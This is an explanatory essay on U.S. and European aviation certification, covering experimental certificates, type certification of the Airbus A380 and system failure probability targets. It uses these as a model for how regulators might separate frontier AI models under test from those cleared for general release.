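# Experimental and certified status in aviation as a model for AI releases

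## The two statuses and the question they raise for AI

In aviation law, an aircraft's certificate determines what people may use it for. An airliner with a standard certificate may carry paying passengers. Its prototype flies under an experimental certificate, which allows the maker to test it, demonstrate it to customers and train crews in it, but not to sell seats on it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants both certificates. An experimental aircraft therefore also flies legally, after an official has looked at it, accepted that it can fly safely for a stated purpose, and attached limits.

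AI developers mostly work without a formal division of this kind. A company usually decides for itself when a model it has been testing becomes a product that anyone can use. Some people in the industry want that to change. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modeled on the FAA. Whether aviation is a good model depends on what its statuses are, and popular accounts tend to treat several of them as one.

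### Four approvals

When people call an aircraft "certified", they may mean any of four approvals. Each covers something different, and only the one issued to the airline allows it to sell tickets.

A type certificate is a judgment about a design, based on its drawings, specifications and test results. It does not by itself allow an aircraft to fly. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the FAA must issue one when it finds that an aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the agency's minimum standards. The agency either runs the tests it considers necessary or has the applicant run them. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates.

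A production certificate covers a manufacturer's ability to build copies of an approved design. Before issuing one, the FAA must inspect a copy and find that the copies will conform to the type certificate.

An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The owner applies for it, and the FAA has to find both that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and that, after inspection, it is "in condition for safe operation." An aircraft can meet one requirement without meeting the other. It may match its drawings but have a cracked wing spar, or be in excellent condition but have an engine nobody approved for it.

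The first three approvals work together so that makers prove most of what they need to once, for the design and the factory, which saves work on each aircraft. The current regulations are in *Airworthiness Certificates* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules. A new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate is entitled to a standard airworthiness certificate "without further showing," though the FAA may still inspect it. If the maker has only a type certificate, it must supply a statement of conformity for the aircraft, and the FAA must inspect the aircraft before making its finding. The airworthiness certificate passes to the next owner when the aircraft is sold, and it stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

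The eCFR's *General requirements* also requires a company that wants to operate as an air carrier to have an Air Carrier Certificate and operations specifications, which set out the authorizations, limitations and procedures for each kind of flying it does. Someone who buys an airworthy Boeing and sells seats on it without that certificate breaks the law. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* requires the FAA to consider an air carrier's duty to provide service "with the highest possible degree of safety" whenever it issues a certificate.

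### Standard and special certificates

The FAA issues two classes of airworthiness certificate, standard and special. It gives standard certificates to aircraft with type certificates in the ordinary categories, which range from small private airplanes to large airliners (the transport category), and also to manned balloons and a few special classes of aircraft. Special certificates cover a mixed group, and the FAA's *Special Airworthiness Certificates* describes each category.

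| Special category | What the certificate rests on | Which aircraft, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | A type certificate for a simple design | Pleasure and personal flying; some rental and instruction; no carrying people or goods for hire |
| Restricted | A type certificate for special purposes | Crop spraying, surveying, pipeline patrol, banner towing and similar work |
| Limited | A limited type certificate | Converted surplus military aircraft; no carrying people or goods for compensation or hire |
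| Provisional | A provisional type certificate, valid for 24 or 12 months | Special-purpose operations while the provisional certificate lasts |
| Light-sport | The manufacturer's statement that the aircraft meets an industry consensus standard | Light airplanes, gliders, powered parachutes, balloons and the like |
| Experimental | Condition for safe operation, without a type certificate or without conformity to one | Research, showing compliance with the rules, crew training, exhibition, racing, market surveys, home-built aircraft |
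| Special flight permit | Ability to fly safely, even if the aircraft does not currently meet the requirements | Particular tasks such as reaching a repair base, delivery, or escape from danger |

Several of these special categories still require a type certificate of some sort, so an aircraft in a special category can have an approved design. But the FAA issues an experimental certificate for an aircraft that has no type certificate, or no longer conforms to the one it has, as long as it is in a condition for safe operation. The agency thus drops the standard certificate's requirement that the aircraft conform to an approved design, keeps the requirement that it be in safe condition, and compensates by limiting how it may be used.

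The experimental category also covers two rather different groups of aircraft. Manufacturers use it as a temporary stage. Their certificates for research and development, or for flights to show compliance, last at most three years before renewal, and a manufacturer seeking a type certificate hopes to move out of the category. For amateurs who build their own aircraft, experimental status is normally permanent, because their certificates do not expire unless the FAA has good cause to set an expiry date. The comparison with AI relies on the manufacturer's case, in which a product under test is meant to go on sale, so evidence about home-built aircraft applies less directly.

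### How the line arose in the United States

The first sentence of the U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926), which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20 of that year, defines air commerce, starting with the carrying of "persons or property for hire." The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* lists the Secretary of Commerce's duties under the act, including licensing pilots, issuing airworthiness certificates and investigating accidents. A new Aeronautics Branch in the Commerce Department took on the work, and its first regulations took effect on December 31, 1926. They required operators to have an aircraft licensed before carrying persons for hire (General Aviation News, 2011).

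The type certificate began as an optional convenience for manufacturers. According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, a company that built airplanes "in quantities" to an identical pattern could apply for one by submitting drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. If the design passed, an inspector checked that the airplane matched the papers, and flight tests followed. The company then swore an affidavit every quarter that the airplanes it was building did not deviate from the approved type. Without a type certificate, each airplane had to go through the same analysis and tests individually before it got its airworthiness certificate.

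The Buhl company applied on January 31, 1927, for certification of its Airster CA-3, an open three-seat biplane, and received Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 about eight weeks later, on March 29. Buhl built only a few Airsters of this model. The Branch was short of money and staff, and in October it set out minimum engineering standards in a detailed handbook to speed up certification. According to FAA figures, it had issued 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927 and 287 by mid-January 1930.

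Charles Lindbergh's *Spirit of St. Louis*, the single-seat airplane he flew from New York to Paris in May 1927, dates from these unsettled months and carried the mark N-X-211. The American Aviation Historical Society takes the X to indicate experimental registration, which would suit an airplane that was not a production design, but notes that the government did not officially adopt X for experimental aircraft until 1929. This Day in Aviation also records an experimental number and no type certificate, though it names the Civil Aeronautics Authority, which did not exist until 1938, as the responsible agency. The airplane was experimental in any ordinary sense and was marked that way, but the formal category seems to have come about two years later.

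By the late 1930s, the rules clearly separated experimental aircraft from certified ones. The Aeronautics Branch had become the Bureau of Air Commerce, whose *Civil Air Regulations* (1937) used a letter in each aircraft's mark to show its class. C meant full compliance with the airworthiness requirements for carrying persons or property, "for or without hire." R meant partial compliance, which allowed stated industrial jobs but no passengers. X meant an experimental certificate. The Bureau's *Civil Air Regulations* (1939), which include amendments up to May 1938, define the type, production, airworthiness and experimental certificates separately. They define an experimental aircraft as one certificated for experimentation in flight, to determine or improve its characteristics, in which an inspector has found "no unairworthy feature." Only the crew needed to operate an R or X aircraft could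 ride in it, which excluded even unpaid passengers such as the pilot's friends.

Anyone who could read the mark could therefore tell what kind of aircraft carried it. According to the FAA's *Aircraft N-Number History*, the government dropped the letters from new registrations at the end of 1948 and instead required a sign at the cockpit entrance with the word "Experimental," "Restricted" or "Limited."

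Much of today's statute on certificates comes from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The FAA's current rules on airworthiness certificates date from 1964 and have been amended many times, and the agency last revised the list of categories in July 2025. Other countries run comparable systems. According to the university textbook *Aircraft Classifications & Regulations*, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts standards, and each state either puts them into its own law or gives notice that it departs from them.

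### The terms on the AI side

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's help, which is why Amodei wants the law to require AI companies to keep their weights under strong security.

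General release means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer. A developer can do this by running the model on its own machines and answering requests, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot then recall. A limited preview makes the model available only to a restricted group, either before general release or instead of it. Internal deployment means the developer uses its own model for real work within the company, such as writing software. This has no close counterpart in aviation, because an aircraft maker earns little from flying a prototype itself, while an AI company may get much of a model's value without releasing it.

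An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers publish the results in a system card, or model card, which also describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. A system card resembles the data that a manufacturer submits for a type certificate, except that the developer usually also decides whether to release the model. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from causing serious harm or being used to cause it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts.

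A compute threshold is a rule that covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Like the weight and seating limits that sort airplanes into categories, it is crude, but a developer can apply it before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

### Two parts of the question

Could a formal line like aviation's separate frontier models under test from those cleared for general release? Part of the difficulty is defining the line so that a developer and a regulator can tell in advance, with little dispute, which side a given model is on and what its status permits. In aviation, certified status applies to an approved design and to the machines that conform to it. Copies of a model's weights are exact, so there would be little need for an equivalent of the factory's approval. But a model can behave differently after further training, with other instructions, with new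 tools, or without its safeguards, and it is not obvious which of these changes should count as a new design.

Aviation rules and engineering practice are relevant here because they show how much a regulator has to specify before "meets the standard" has a definite meaning. Tests of AI models are also relevant, because a certificate would be meaningless if the evaluation it depends on could not support a finding comparable to "in condition for safe operation." Accident statistics can show whether certified aircraft are safer than experimental ones, and how much of any difference is due to the certificate rather than the pilots and the kind of flying.

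Enforcement is the other part of the question, and a clear definition would not settle it. An airplane is large, carries a registration mark and has to land somewhere, whereas a developer can use a model internally without outsiders knowing, and a thief or a careless employee can copy the weights. Accident investigations are useful evidence, especially those in which an operator carried paying passengers on an aircraft not authorized to carry them, because they show how people evade an existing legal limit and how long the regulator takes to notice. For AI, the record of releases in 2025 and 2026 shows which restrictions developers kept to and whether they could withdraw a model after releasing it. Existing laws and proposals bear on both definition and enforcement. Their wording shows where legislators have tried to draw a line, and the powers and penalties they contain show who, if anyone,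 could stop a release.

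## What an experimental certificate allows and forbids

An experimental certificate hardly restricts what kind of aircraft can hold it. The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025), a chart comparing sectors of light aviation, lists seats, weight, top speed, engine, propeller and landing gear as "not prescribed" for experimental aircraft. A prototype airliner and a two-seater built in a garage both qualify. The restrictions cover what people use the aircraft for, where they fly it, whom they carry and what payment they take.

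In July 2025, the FAA published *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (MOSAIC), a package of amendments that took effect in two stages, on October 22, 2025 and July 24, 2026. The FAA explained in the rule that it sets the rigor of certification by how much an operation exposes the public to risk. The chart rates that exposure "very low/low" for experimental aircraft and "low/med" for small type-certificated ones. Exposure is low for experimental aircraft because their operating limits keep most of the public away from them, not because a homemade airplane is less likely to crash than a factory-built Cessna. Whenever the FAA relaxes one of those limits, it therefore weakens its reason for not requiring a type certificate.

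### Purposes and paperwork

An applicant has to pick from a closed list of purposes. In mid-July 2026, the eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* contained eleven.

| Purpose | What it covers | How long the certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Testing new designs, equipment, installations, operating techniques or uses | 3 years, renewable |
| Showing compliance | Flights toward a type certificate, or to prove a major design change | 3 years, renewable |
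| Crew training | Training the applicant's own flight crews | 3 years, renewable |
| Market surveys | Market surveys, sales demonstrations, training customers' crews | 3 years, renewable |
| Exhibition | Air shows, film and television, with the practice and travel they need | No fixed end |
| Air racing | Races, practice for them and travel to them | No fixed end |
| Amateur-built | Aircraft that people mostly built themselves, for education or recreation | No fixed end |
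| Primary kit-built | Simple aircraft assembled from a kit without the manufacturer's supervision | No fixed end |
| Light-sport (three separate purposes) | Older light-sport aircraft, newer kits, and aircraft that have left the light-sport category | No fixed end |

The three-year term is new; these certificates used to last one year. A twelfth purpose, operating former military aircraft, took effect on July 24, 2026, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA).

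An applicant for an experimental certificate has to submit fairly little. Under the eCFR rules, the FAA requires a statement of purpose and enough data to identify the aircraft, such as photographs. An applicant planning an experiment must also give its aim, the estimated hours or number of flights, the areas where it will take place, and drawings or dimensioned photographs of the aircraft from three sides. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can demand any other information it finds necessary to protect the public. The list does not include a stress analysis or a report of tests against a published standard, which are the core of type certification.

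The FAA issued a version of its instructions to inspectors, *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* (2026), on January 30, 2026, and has since circulated a draft replacement with the same title to match the MOSAIC changes. Under the draft, the applicant describes the planned flying in a "program letter." The inspector checks that the plan fits a listed purpose and that the letter is detailed enough for the FAA to write suitable limits. The inspector then examines the aircraft, checks that it is marked "Experimental," and decides whether it is in a condition for safe operation. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and the inspector may stop work when the evidence falls short.

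An aircraft can have several purposes. The draft's example is an air-show airplane whose owner also wants to fly it as a chase plane for a research project. The owner can hold a certificate for each purpose, and the exhibition certificate continues when the research ends. If the inspector puts both purposes on one certificate, the shorter term applies to both. The program letter must also describe any change in the aircraft's configuration between purposes, including systems the operator switches on or off.

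Selling aircraft is usually not an acceptable purpose for an experimental certificate. Under the draft, inspectors should reject, for example, an application from someone who imports or assembles an airplane and wants the certificate to help find a buyer. The exception is the market-survey certificate, which lets U.S. aircraft manufacturers, engine makers, and people who have altered a certified design show customers an unfinished product. Applicants must have an inspection and maintenance program and show that the aircraft has flown at least 50 hours, or 5 if it is an altered version of a certified type, unless the FAA accepts a reason for fewer hours.

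The broader the stated purpose, the less it restricts the owner. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association notes in *know your limitations* that the requirement may be confining for a research aircraft but much less so for an amateur-built one. The purpose "operating amateur-built aircraft" covers nearly any recreational flight a private owner would want to make.

### Where the aircraft may fly

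The rules protect bystanders mainly by keeping aircraft away from them. The eCFR's *Flight test areas*, section 91.305 of the federal aviation regulations, allows flight tests of any aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Most of the other limits are in section 91.319. In the eCFR text of June 2026, an experimental aircraft must stay within an area the FAA assigns until someone shows that it is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and in every maneuver the pilot will perform, and that it has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features.

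For an amateur-built airplane, this stage is called Phase I, and its length has traditionally depended on the engine and propeller. If the FAA has certified the two as a combination, the usual requirement is 25 hours of flight; otherwise it is 40. Hours are a rough measure of how thoroughly an airplane has been tested, because a pilot can fly gentle circuits for 40 hours without finding out how it behaves near a stall. Since 2023, owners have been able to complete a written program of test tasks instead of flying a set number of hours. The pilot normally flies alone, although a separate FAA program allows a qualified second pilot to help.

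Phase I ends when the owner or pilot records in the aircraft's log that the aircraft has met the conditions. No FAA official has to fly the airplane or review the test data. The agency relies on the owner's word in letting the aircraft leave its test area, and it can do so partly because the other limits still apply.

An experimental aircraft may not fly over a densely populated area or in a congested airway without special permission. Until July 2026, the rule provided for permission to take off and land over such areas, which an owner based at a city airport can hardly avoid. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* describes the agency's wider power, from July 24, to allow certain aircraft to fly over populated areas, in congested airways or both in all phases of flight. Under the draft instructions, operators of some former military aircraft,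 including multiengine jets and turbine helicopters, must provide better evidence of the aircraft's condition if they want to fly over cities, by following the military's program of structural inspections or a similar one.

The pilot must also fly by day and under visual flight rules, meaning in weather clear enough to navigate and avoid other aircraft by eye, unless the FAA specifically authorizes something else. When using air traffic services, the operator must tell controllers that the aircraft is experimental, and they can then take that into account, for example when choosing its route.

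### Who may be on board

Section 91.319 requires the operator to tell each person carried that the aircraft is experimental, but it does not prescribe any wording or require a signature. The FAA may also limit who can ride. It makes sense to treat passengers differently from bystanders because a passenger, unlike someone living under the flight path, can hear the warning and decline to get in.

The FAA's *Operating Limitations for Experimental Exhibition Aircraft* (2011), a memorandum from its lawyers, shows how specific a limit on passengers can be. Under the standard conditions for an exhibition aircraft at that time, only people essential to the flight could be on board during the display. On the way to and from the show, or during flights to keep the pilot proficient, the operator could fill every seat the aircraft was designed to have, as long as nobody paid.

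The only numerical limit on occupants comes from the pilot's qualifications. A pilot flying under the simplified medical rules for private flying may not operate an experimental aircraft with more than seven people aboard, including the pilot.

### When payment is illegal

For many years, section 91.319 barred anyone from operating an experimental aircraft while "carrying persons or property for compensation or hire," with no further qualification (FAA, *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, 2008 printed regulations). The FAA has read this more narrowly than a ban on making money with the aircraft, which is how owners and even lawyers often summarize it.

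David Josephson wanted to attach his own magnetic sensors to an amateur-built airplane he could use, fly surveys and perhaps sell copies of the data. The FAA (2013) replied that there was not "a complete prohibition" on using experimental aircraft for compensation or hire. Section 91.319(a) did not specifically forbid the surveys, even if he later sold the results, because he would not be carrying passengers or other people's property.

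The letter also described limits that could rule out the surveys. The FAA's instructions at the time required every amateur-built aircraft to have a limitation restricting it to recreation and education after Phase I. If Josephson's airplane had that limitation or one like it, he could fly the surveys only if they were solely for recreation and education. He might also need a commercial pilot certificate. If the airplane had instead held an experimental certificate as a light-sport aircraft, the surveys would have been illegal even without that limitation, because the regulation forbids nearly all operation of those aircraft for compensation or hire, whether or not anyone is carried. A light-sport owner may be paid for little more than towing gliders or authorized training. Whether the survey flights were lawful therefore depended on the experimental purpose listed on the certificate and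 the limitations that came with it.

The 2011 memorandum considered a proposal from the operator of a military jet trainer certificated for exhibition. The operator wanted to charge members of the public to be filmed at the controls and give them a DVD afterward. Exhibition includes motion pictures, and the FAA's local office asked whether the customer might count as the star of one. The lawyers were not persuaded, because the operator would be taking money to carry the customer as well as to film, and a DVD meant mainly for the customer's personal use was not the sort of production that the exhibition purpose covers.

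Reigel (2024), in *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations*, explains that the FAA does not treat a flight as for hire when it carries only the operator's own employees who are necessary for the purpose of the flight. A company pilot may also carry company property in a company airplane, but the flight becomes illegal if another firm pays to have its property carried on the same trip. A company flying its own employees and property is about as close as aviation comes to internal deployment of an AI model, though the flight must still match the purpose on the certificate.

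In October 2024 the FAA published a new version of the payment clause, which took effect on December 1. It still concerns the carriage of persons or property for compensation or hire, but now applies the ban to operations in four groups:

- operations that require an air carrier or commercial operator certificate;
- operations in section 119.1(e), a list of paid flying that does not need such a certificate, including some sightseeing and aerial survey flights;
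- fractional ownership programs that require FAA management specifications, in which several owners share aircraft through a manager;
- operations under the rules for foreign air carriers, helicopters carrying external loads, and agricultural aircraft.

The new wording is probably a smaller concession than it looks. Selling seats to the public normally requires an air carrier certificate, and section 119.1(e) covers much of the smaller business that does not. The FAA's 2025 chart still marks carrying passengers or cargo for hire in experimental aircraft as "no", except in space support vehicles. These are launch or reentry craft, or parts of them, used for ordinary flights in the air. A separate exception allows some paid flight training. The chart lists aerial work only as part of research and development.

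According to Reigel, the regulation used to prohibit leasing any experimental aircraft but now prohibits leasing only light-sport aircraft with experimental certificates, with small exceptions.

Limits on commercial use protect people whom a warning might not. Ticket buyers usually assume that an authority has checked the aircraft, and they have little chance of judging it themselves. The seller also has a reason to make the warning sound like a formality. The FAA keeps most paid carriage out of the experimental category, which lets the public keep relying on that assumption and limits what a manufacturer can earn from an uncertified design.

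### Limits for one aircraft, and penalties for breaking them

Owners must obey the general rules and also the operating limitations that the FAA issues with each experimental certificate. Section 91.319(i) lets the FAA add any limitation it considers necessary. These limitations can stay in force after the policy behind them changes. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *New Inspection Privileges for Amateur-Built Aircraft May Require New Operating Limitations* (2025) describes an example from the MOSAIC reforms, which let repairmen with light-sport training carry out the yearly inspection of any amateur-built aircraft. Most such aircraft certificated since at least 1994 have a limitation that specifies who may do the inspection, and it takes priority over the general rule, so their owners have to get new limitations from the FAA before they can benefit. The old flat ban on paid carriage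 was also a standard limitation for exhibition aircraft in 2011, so an owner who reads only the revised regulation could easily get the law wrong.

Because these limits are part of the certificate, breaking one has several legal consequences. The FAA's lawyers advised that the operator of the jet trainer would violate section 91.319, the separate duty under section 91.9 to follow the aircraft's limitations, and the federal statute against flying in breach of a certificate's terms. The FAA can suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate or the aircraft's, and can then require the owner to hand over the aircraft's certificate. Owners must also make the aircraft available for inspection on request.

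Violators can also face fines. In 2024 Congress raised the general maximum for companies from $25,000 to $75,000 per violation, and each flight can be a separate violation. The maximum for individuals and small businesses is much lower, so a private pilot probably has more to fear from losing the right to fly. For a large manufacturer, $75,000 is small compared with the cost of a test program, so the main deterrent has to be the threat to its certificates and its pending approval.

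Violations are often hard to prove. The local office told the lawyers that operators describe paying customers as friends along on a practice flight, and that payment may be hard to establish. The lawyers replied only that this had to be decided case by case. They also discussed a 2009 case, *Administrator v. Gilliss*, about a passenger carried during a parade flyover. The limitation at issue barred nonessential passengers while the pilot exhibited the aircraft's capabilities, and the judge found no evidence that a simple flyover exhibited any. The FAA concluded that it could still bring such cases but would need solid evidence of what the aircraft did in the air.

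An FAA inspector who sees an advertisement for paid jet rides can act before any customer takes off. The general flying rules in part 91 prohibit the flights but not the offer to sell them. However, part 119, which covers commercial operators, forbids people to advertise an operation without the authorization this part requires.

### Europe, Britain and flights abroad

European Union law has a similar status, the permit to fly, for aircraft that do not meet the normal airworthiness requirements but can fly safely under defined conditions. Its purposes include development, showing compliance, crew training, market surveys, exhibitions and racing, as well as delivery and ferry flights that would need a special flight permit in the United States. The "flight conditions," which cover the aircraft's configuration and any restrictions on route, crew or passengers, are approved separately from the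 permit. When they concern the safety of the design, the EU Aviation Safety Agency or an approved design organization approves them. A national authority or an approved company then issues the permit. Most permits last no more than 12 months. Amateur-built aircraft are largely outside this system, and member states regulate them under national law.

Britain kept the European permit to fly when it left the EU. It also has a national permit for homebuilt and historic aircraft, which normally excludes commercial passenger flights. Early experiments with aircraft of up to 2,000 kilograms can use a simpler process called the "E Conditions." The experimenter appoints a competent person, who assesses the aircraft and the test plan and takes responsibility for them, and sends a declaration to the Civil Aviation Authority. The authority does not have to approve the design before the first flight,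 so a small team can find out whether an idea works before going through a full regulatory review.

A US experimental certificate does not by itself allow an aircraft to fly in other countries. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, obliges each member state to recognize another's airworthiness certificate only if the requirements behind it meet or exceed the international minimum standards. An experimental certificate is issued without requiring the applicant to show that the aircraft meets those standards. Each country on the route can therefore decide how much risk to accept over its own territory, and the operator needs its permission, either for the particular flight or under a standing arrangement such as the one Canada has for American homebuilts.

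## How an aircraft type is certified

A manufacturer needs a type certificate to move a design from the experimental category into airline service, and it usually applies years before a prototype flies. The Airbus A380 is a useful example because the American rules of its day had no adequate standards for its cabin. Airbus planned an airliner that would weigh up to 1.235 million pounds and typically seat 555 people on two full-length decks.

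### Application and certification basis

The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, requires only a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever basic data the applicant has to start an application. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the applicant then briefs the agency on the aircraft and its systems, and the agency assigns a project manager and starts to assess the risks. Next, they settle the certification basis, the list of requirements that this design has to meet.

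Most of the list comes from the rules in force on the date of application, which for large airliners are in part 25. The date is fixed so that a manufacturer does not have to redesign a half-finished aircraft whenever the FAA amends a rule. But an application for a transport aircraft lapses after five years unless the FAA agreed at the start to a longer period, so a company cannot keep using old rules indefinitely. A company that runs late can apply again, or move its application date forward and meet the rules in force on the new date. An applicant can also volunteer to meet a newer amendment, but must then meet any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

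Airbus needed the extra time to certify the A380. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) on the airplane's stairways, Airbus applied to the European authorities in January 1998 and to the FAA that August, and asked for seven years because the A380 was complex and had many new features. The FAA agreed. When the schedule slipped, Airbus chose a new application date of December 20, 1999, and kept the seven years. The FAA reviewed the certification basis and found that the later date did not change it. The European Union's regulator, EASA (2023), gives December 12, 2006 as the date of its first A380 certificate, eight days before the FAA's seven-year period ended.

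### Special conditions

When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the published rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes extra requirements, called special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models along FAA lines, reports 32 special conditions for the A380. EASA's data sheet lists 50, though some of these cover optional equipment and later additions, such as showers and enclosed passenger suites. The UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00158 for Airbus A380* (2026) repeats the European list, because Britain accepted EASA's earlier approvals instead of redoing the work.

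EASA attributes 38 of its 50 conditions to novel design features and three to unconventional uses. It imposed the other nine, including one on fuel tanks, because experience with other products had shown that unsafe conditions might develop. A regulator with this power can apply the lesson of one company's accident to another company's new design without first rewriting the general rules.

Some special conditions are very specific. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) on gusts required Airbus to investigate "gust gradient distances in the range of 30 feet to 435 feet." A gust gradient distance is how far the airplane travels while a gust builds to its peak. The ordinary rule's upper limit is 350 feet. The FAA set the higher limit at 12.5 times the wing's average width from front to back. The FAA (2006) also set conditions on how the airplane's novel systems would cope with strong radio fields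 and the loss of normal electrical power.

The stairway condition has fewer numbers. It requires at least two stairways between the decks, one of which "accommodates the carriage of an incapacitated person from one deck to the other." People must be able to go up or down at "an adequate rate" in probable emergencies, even if someone falls on the stairs. The flight attendants' union wanted the FAA to require steps of uniform size. The agency replied that it preferred to specify performance, and that efficient, safe stairs would very likely have uniform steps. This approach allows more room for new designs but doesn't define what counts as adequate.

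The FAA and Airbus had worked on that wording for years. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) reprints the version they had agreed on by February 2003, which did not mention a person falling. The FAA published a draft for comment in August 2005 and issued the final condition in August 2006, less than four months before the European certificate.

Boeing also commented, objecting to a separate condition that required a view of the ground outside each emergency exit. It argued that the FAA was imposing a rule adopted after Airbus had applied. Boeing presumably cared about the principle because it also depends on fixed application dates. The FAA answered that two decks of evacuees and closely spaced slides were novel enough to justify the condition.

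### Agreeing on the proof, then supplying it

For each requirement, the applicant also has to agree with the FAA on a means of compliance, the method it will use to show that the design meets the requirement. This may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or a comparison with an earlier design. Inman, Fischer and colleagues explain in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026) that the FAA records these negotiations in "issue papers." The paper on the certification basis tends to take longest for an unusual aircraft, because the applicant has to support each standard it proposes with extensive data.

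The choice of method can be as contentious as the requirement. The flight attendants' union told the FAA that analysis was not an acceptable way to show that passengers from two decks could merge on the A380's stairs. The agency thought testing was more likely but refused to rule out analysis.

A regulator may also accept a design that does not literally meet a rule if other features make up for it. This is called an equivalent safety finding. EASA's data sheet for the A380 lists 33 of these findings and no exemptions. One allowed Airbus to use computer simulation and similarity to other designs in showing that the aircraft would hold in the fragments if a high-energy rotor broke.

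Before the official flight tests, the applicant must show that the structure meets the rules, finish the necessary ground tests, and confirm that the test aircraft matches the design on paper. The applicant also gives the FAA a report of its own flight tests, signed by its test pilot. It normally may not change the aircraft between showing these things and presenting it to the FAA, because the official results would then describe a different aircraft. If the applicant's pilot is unwilling to fly a required test, testing stops until the applicant shows that it has corrected the problem.

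Ground tests can contradict the calculations. In February 2006, engineers bent the wings of an A380 test airframe until one broke at about 1.45 times the highest load expected in service, short of the required 1.5. Airbus strengthened the wing and used analysis, corrected by the test results, to show that the new version would pass. In an evacuation test the next month, 853 volunteers and 20 crew left an A380 in the dark through half its exits in 78 seconds, within the 90 allowed.

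At the end, the applicant signs a statement that it has complied with every requirement, and the FAA makes its own finding on compliance. The agency must also find that the aircraft is safe for its category, meaning that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". It could therefore reject an aircraft that meets every requirement if somebody noticed a danger the requirements don't cover.

### One in a billion

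An airliner's systems must meet a separate safety standard, section 25.1309, which requires failures to be rarer the worse their effects would be. The FAA amended the standard in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and explained how to comply in a new advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced one from 1988. The circular is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

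| Class of failure | Typical effect | Term for the allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
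| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The FAA also defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen during the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total, and a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of happening at least once.

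The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Regulators derived it with rough arithmetic from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, which gives one in ten million, and divided that by 100, their guess at the number of ways systems could cause a catastrophe. If a design had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of accidents from them would be six over the life of the fleet of 1,000.

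No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, even if its calculated probability is low. Under the circular, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight. They must also look for latent failures, such as a backup pump that broke weeks ago without anyone noticing, and eliminate the significant ones where practical. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the target as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily sufficient evidence, because the inputs are uncertain.

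For some equipment, such as emergency slides and lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of an estimate of the probability of failure, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate one. AI regulators may need the same option, since people use general-purpose models in situations far more varied than evacuations.

### What test flights can and cannot prove

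After showing compliance with the individual rules, the manufacturer flies the aircraft further to check that everything works reliably. Part 21 requires at least 300 hours of this flying if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Suppose nothing fails in *n* hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate *r*, the probability of a clean record is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record that clean would have had only a 5% chance:

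e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With *n* = 300, the bound is about one failure in 100 hours, which is ten million times the target for a catastrophic failure. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying alone, the manufacturer would need about three billion hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years to fly that many.

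The certificate has to depend mainly on analysis of the design. Engineers know from long experience with individual parts how often they fail, and they arrange the parts so that several have to fail together before the airplane is in danger. Test flights check this analysis. If a pilot switches off a hydraulic system and the airplane becomes much harder to control than predicted, the engineers have misjudged either the system or how serious its loss would be.

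Engine shutdowns are an example of this multiplication. For two-engine airliners approved to fly more than three hours from a suitable airport, part 21 sets a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, or one per 100,000. At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops in any given hour is about 2 in 100,000. If the nearest airport is four hours away, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way is about 4 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 8 in 10 billion, slightly less than one in a billion.

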